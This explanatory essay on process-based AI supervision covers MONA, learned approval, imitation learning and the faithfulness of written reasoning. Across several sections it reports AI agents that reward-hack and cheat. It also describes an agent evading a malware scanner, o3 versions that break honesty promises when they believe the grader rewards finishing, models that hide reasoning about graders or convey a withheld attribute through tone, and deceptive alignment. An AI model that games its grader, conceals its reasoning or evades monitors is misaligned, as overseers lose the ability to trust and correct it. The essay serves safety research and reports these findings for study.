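Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the results from DeepMind's released data and adds some small experiments. DeepMind calculated approval exactly, using a policy that already played as intended. Heath instead took approval from simple statistical models that had learned from examples to predict intended play and cheating.

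| Training | Cheated | Played as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

MONA achieved the 99.9% result with a perfect guide, and overseers who could always provide one would already know how to do the task.

The learned approval prevented cheating only in a weak sense, because the agent hardly learned to play and, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's experiments, and most settings had only one run. More training might have led to better play or to more cheating. The learned approval also subtracted the estimated chance of cheating, so it could to some extent detect the behaviour that MONA is supposed to prevent without detection.

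Farquhar and colleagues had tested imperfect approval more simply, by adding random errors to the exact values. The agent then often needed to look more than one step ahead to finish the task, but looking too far ahead brought the cheating back. Even with large errors, they could find an intermediate number of steps that avoided both problems. But they knew what cheating looked like in this game, and trainers who don't know what to look for would find it much harder to choose the right number.

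### Can people recognise a method they couldn't devise?

MONA's usefulness depends on how much better people are at judging ideas than at coming up with them. If they were equally good at both, a MONA agent would have little advantage over one that imitated people.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA does at least as well as imitating an expert, as measured by the task's reward, if the approval correctly predicts how well the expert would do from the resulting situation:

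MONA's choice = the action with the highest (immediate reward + expert's expected reward afterwards)

Suppose a chess player would normally choose a move that gives them a 50% chance of winning, but would recognise a better move, with a 60% chance, if someone showed it to them. An agent that imitates the player would learn the first move, while a MONA agent would learn the second.

Lindner expects this advantage to be large in research. In the interview with Filan, he said students often propose ideas that he thinks are great but would not have come up with himself. An agent might therefore become a much better researcher than its overseer by proposing many plans and learning which ones the overseer likes.

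However, some excellent ideas don't look excellent. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, the program AlphaGo played Move 37, which experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty learning this move. Filan is less sure. He recalls that commentators found the move strange but began to see its point once they thought about it, though he agrees they did not immediately recognise it as the best one. He says people need to see about ten more moves before they can appreciate some of the openings that Go programs discovered.

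Filan suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's approval of its moves and measuring how far it could surpass that amateur. The experiment would be useful because modern Go programs can reliably identify good moves. It would also show how much the advantage of judging moves over devising them shrinks as the agent improves.

In a real project, the agent may know things its overseer doesn't. This problem doesn't arise in Go, where everything a player needs to know is on the board. Suppose an agent has spent three months designing a pump and asks to test one seal at 80 degrees. An overseer who has not followed the project can tell that the request is reasonable, but hundreds of other tests would seem just as reasonable. To recognise the one that matters, she may have to learn most of what the agent has learned. The agent might say that it needs the test to resolve its own uncertainty,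 but she can't check whether it is uncertain. And because MONA cuts off later rewards, the pump's eventual success doesn't add to the agent's reward for choosing the right test.

Critics who make this argument expect very capable agents to lose an enormous amount of performance, perhaps so much that they couldn't accomplish anything important. Defenders can reply that overseers need to judge only a sample of the steps, so they could have plenty of time and help from AI assistants. The published experiments can't settle this. Two of them had only two steps, and Lindner says the team had hoped to produce realistic demonstrations but didn't manage to.

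Farquhar and colleagues think people can still supervise most current systems by watching for reward hacking and correcting it, so they do not recommend MONA for those systems. They expect this kind of supervision to fail as systems improve. In their example, an agent learns to make money by sending ransomware, and its owners penalise it whenever a scanner finds malicious code. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA would not encourage compression, because it would not make the plan look any better to an overseer.

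### When approval becomes the target

An agent trained with MONA has an incentive to win approval now, but none to arrange high rewards for later. Farquhar and colleagues prove both points in a simplified model. The agent could exaggerate a plan's benefits or leave out its risks, and if the overseer believed it, training would reinforce this behavior. Chatbots that tell users what they want to hear already do something similar. Lindner regards the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings as nearly MONA, since people typically rate one response at a time.

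In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised the subtler objection that an overseer who thinks ahead can be misled by their own predictions. For example, someone who approves the first paragraph of a book may correctly predict that the book will sell well without realising that it will turn into propaganda. The overseer would then approve the first step of the agent's harmful plan before seeing any results.

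Filan concluded that overseers have no reason to approve the scheme's first step if they don't foresee its success, and will reject the scheme if they foresee both its success and how it comes about. The danger is an overseer who can predict that a plan will succeed but not how. Lindner thinks this is uncommon when people imagine the future themselves, but accepts that a prediction market could put them in that position. A plan to set up a company or write a program could do the same, because an overseer may trust the company or program to reach its target without foreseeing its methods.

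The agent may also develop aims of its own. Knowing what an overseer expects to happen helps an agent predict what the overseer will approve, so training could produce an agent that cares about future outcomes even though it is never rewarded for them. Its aims might agree with the overseer's during training and diverge later, as the CoinRun agent's did when the coin moved. MONA doesn't rule this out, because it only stops training from directly reinforcing multi-step schemes.

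### Models that learn to please their grader

There is now evidence that training can teach a model to pursue its grader's preferences. This is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour, because a model that aims to help its users and one that aims for a high score act alike whenever the grader rewards helping. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart by changing what models believed.

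The researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers used documents instead of stating these preferences in a prompt because a capable model might not believe the prompt or might recognise a test.

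They included a second party, the leadership, because of a problem in early trials. A model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that everyone else shared it and follow it to be helpful. If the leadership wants the opposite, that assumption can no longer explain why the model follows the grader.

The researchers then gave the models a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. They tested two versions of OpenAI's o3, one from earlier and one from later in a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

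| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. It was honest when it thought the grader valued honesty, but testing it only under that belief would have been falsely reassuring.

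Across 14 coding evaluations, Højmark and colleagues also measured harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models more often chose the grader's preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership, though the trend varied in strength between evaluations. Their choices changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. In a separate open model, training that encouraged reward hacking raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

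One limit of the method is that the documents may have made one party more persuasive for reasons unrelated to the model's aims, although the researchers matched the documents for length, tone and variety. They also tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it correctly identified that party.

The o3 run did not test MONA, so the results don't show that training on approval has the same effect. But an overseer who approves steps is also a grader. An agent that has learned to predict what its grader wants could propose good plans while someone is checking them and behave differently when it predicts that nobody is checking. Højmark and colleagues warn that further training may only teach such a model more about what its graders reward.

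### Is imitating people safer?

If a system can learn to pursue approval for its own sake, trainers could instead train it to imitate people, without rewarding results or approval. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced imitator would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever done so, so a system that did would be imitating humans terribly, and an advanced imitator should imitate them well.

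The argument doesn't require the imitator to understand why people act as they do, just as a child can copy an adult tapping a box without knowing the reason for it. Imitators can still do harm, because people lie, steal and start wars, and an imitator may copy that behavior too.

Cohen and Hutter respond to six opposing arguments, most of which involve something dangerous developing inside the imitator. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model with other aims behaves well during training and acts against people later. The model would then imitate accurately only while doing so served those aims. How likely this is depends on the internal workings that training tends to produce, which we can't infer from people's record of not destroying the world.

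Another objection is that nobody has ever been able to take over the world easily, so no recordings show what a person with that power would do. Some people might well use it to dominate everyone else. Defenders can reply that domination falls short of extinction, and that one of many imitators is unlikely to gain such power suddenly. Still, the evidence has a gap here, and clones generally have little to go on in situations their demonstrators never reached.

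An imitator might also be too limited to replace other kinds of AI. People learn new things over months of work on a project. If a system did the same by learning from what succeeded, it would no longer be only an imitator.

The leading language models already combine imitation with rewards. A common precaution is to penalise the model for moving too far from the version that only learned to predict text:

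training score = reward − β × distance from the original model

The larger β is, the closer the model must stay to the original. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this precaution can become unreliable when the original is itself a predictor of trustworthy behaviour. Because a predictor can't be certain what a trustworthy person would do in an unfamiliar situation, it must assign some probability to actions that person would never take. A capable agent can then choose one of those actions and incur only a small penalty. The safety argument for pure imitation therefore doesn't apply to a system that began as an imitator and then learned from rewards.

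### Is the written reasoning the process?

People who supervise a language model's process usually look at what it writes, which may not be what produced its decision. The loan summaries left out nationality but still conveyed it. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally ran the loan experiment with the monitor's score reversed, so that the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The agent still didn't mention it and conveyed it through tone instead. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. A model's writing can therefore conceal its method even when the model isn't penalized for saying the wrong thing.

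The same gap appears in reasoning about graders. On tests designed to reveal such reasoning, the two versions of o3 mentioned their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so they took some of those actions without mentioning the grader. Højmark and colleagues also describe Anthropic's research on what happens inside models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader, even when neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned one. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, which suggests that the model was using that representation.

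According to Højmark and colleagues, Fable 5's unwritten reasoning about graders also increased during training. If models come to solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, the steps they do write may reveal even less about how they reached their answers.

Silent reasoning is a bigger problem for some kinds of process-based supervision than for others. Step-level grading judges the written steps, so a model that works out the answer silently can write whatever steps its grader likes. Ought's proposal relies on small components whose work people can understand, so it becomes harder to carry out as more of that work happens inside one large network. MONA depends less on visible reasoning, because an overseer can judge a proposed action without knowing how the agent thought of it, and the action still gets no credit for later rewards. But a model that can plan silently has more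 opportunity to work out how to mislead the overseer within a single step. Trainers could shorten the steps, but overseers would then have more judgments to make, and the agent would have less room to find a good plan of its own.
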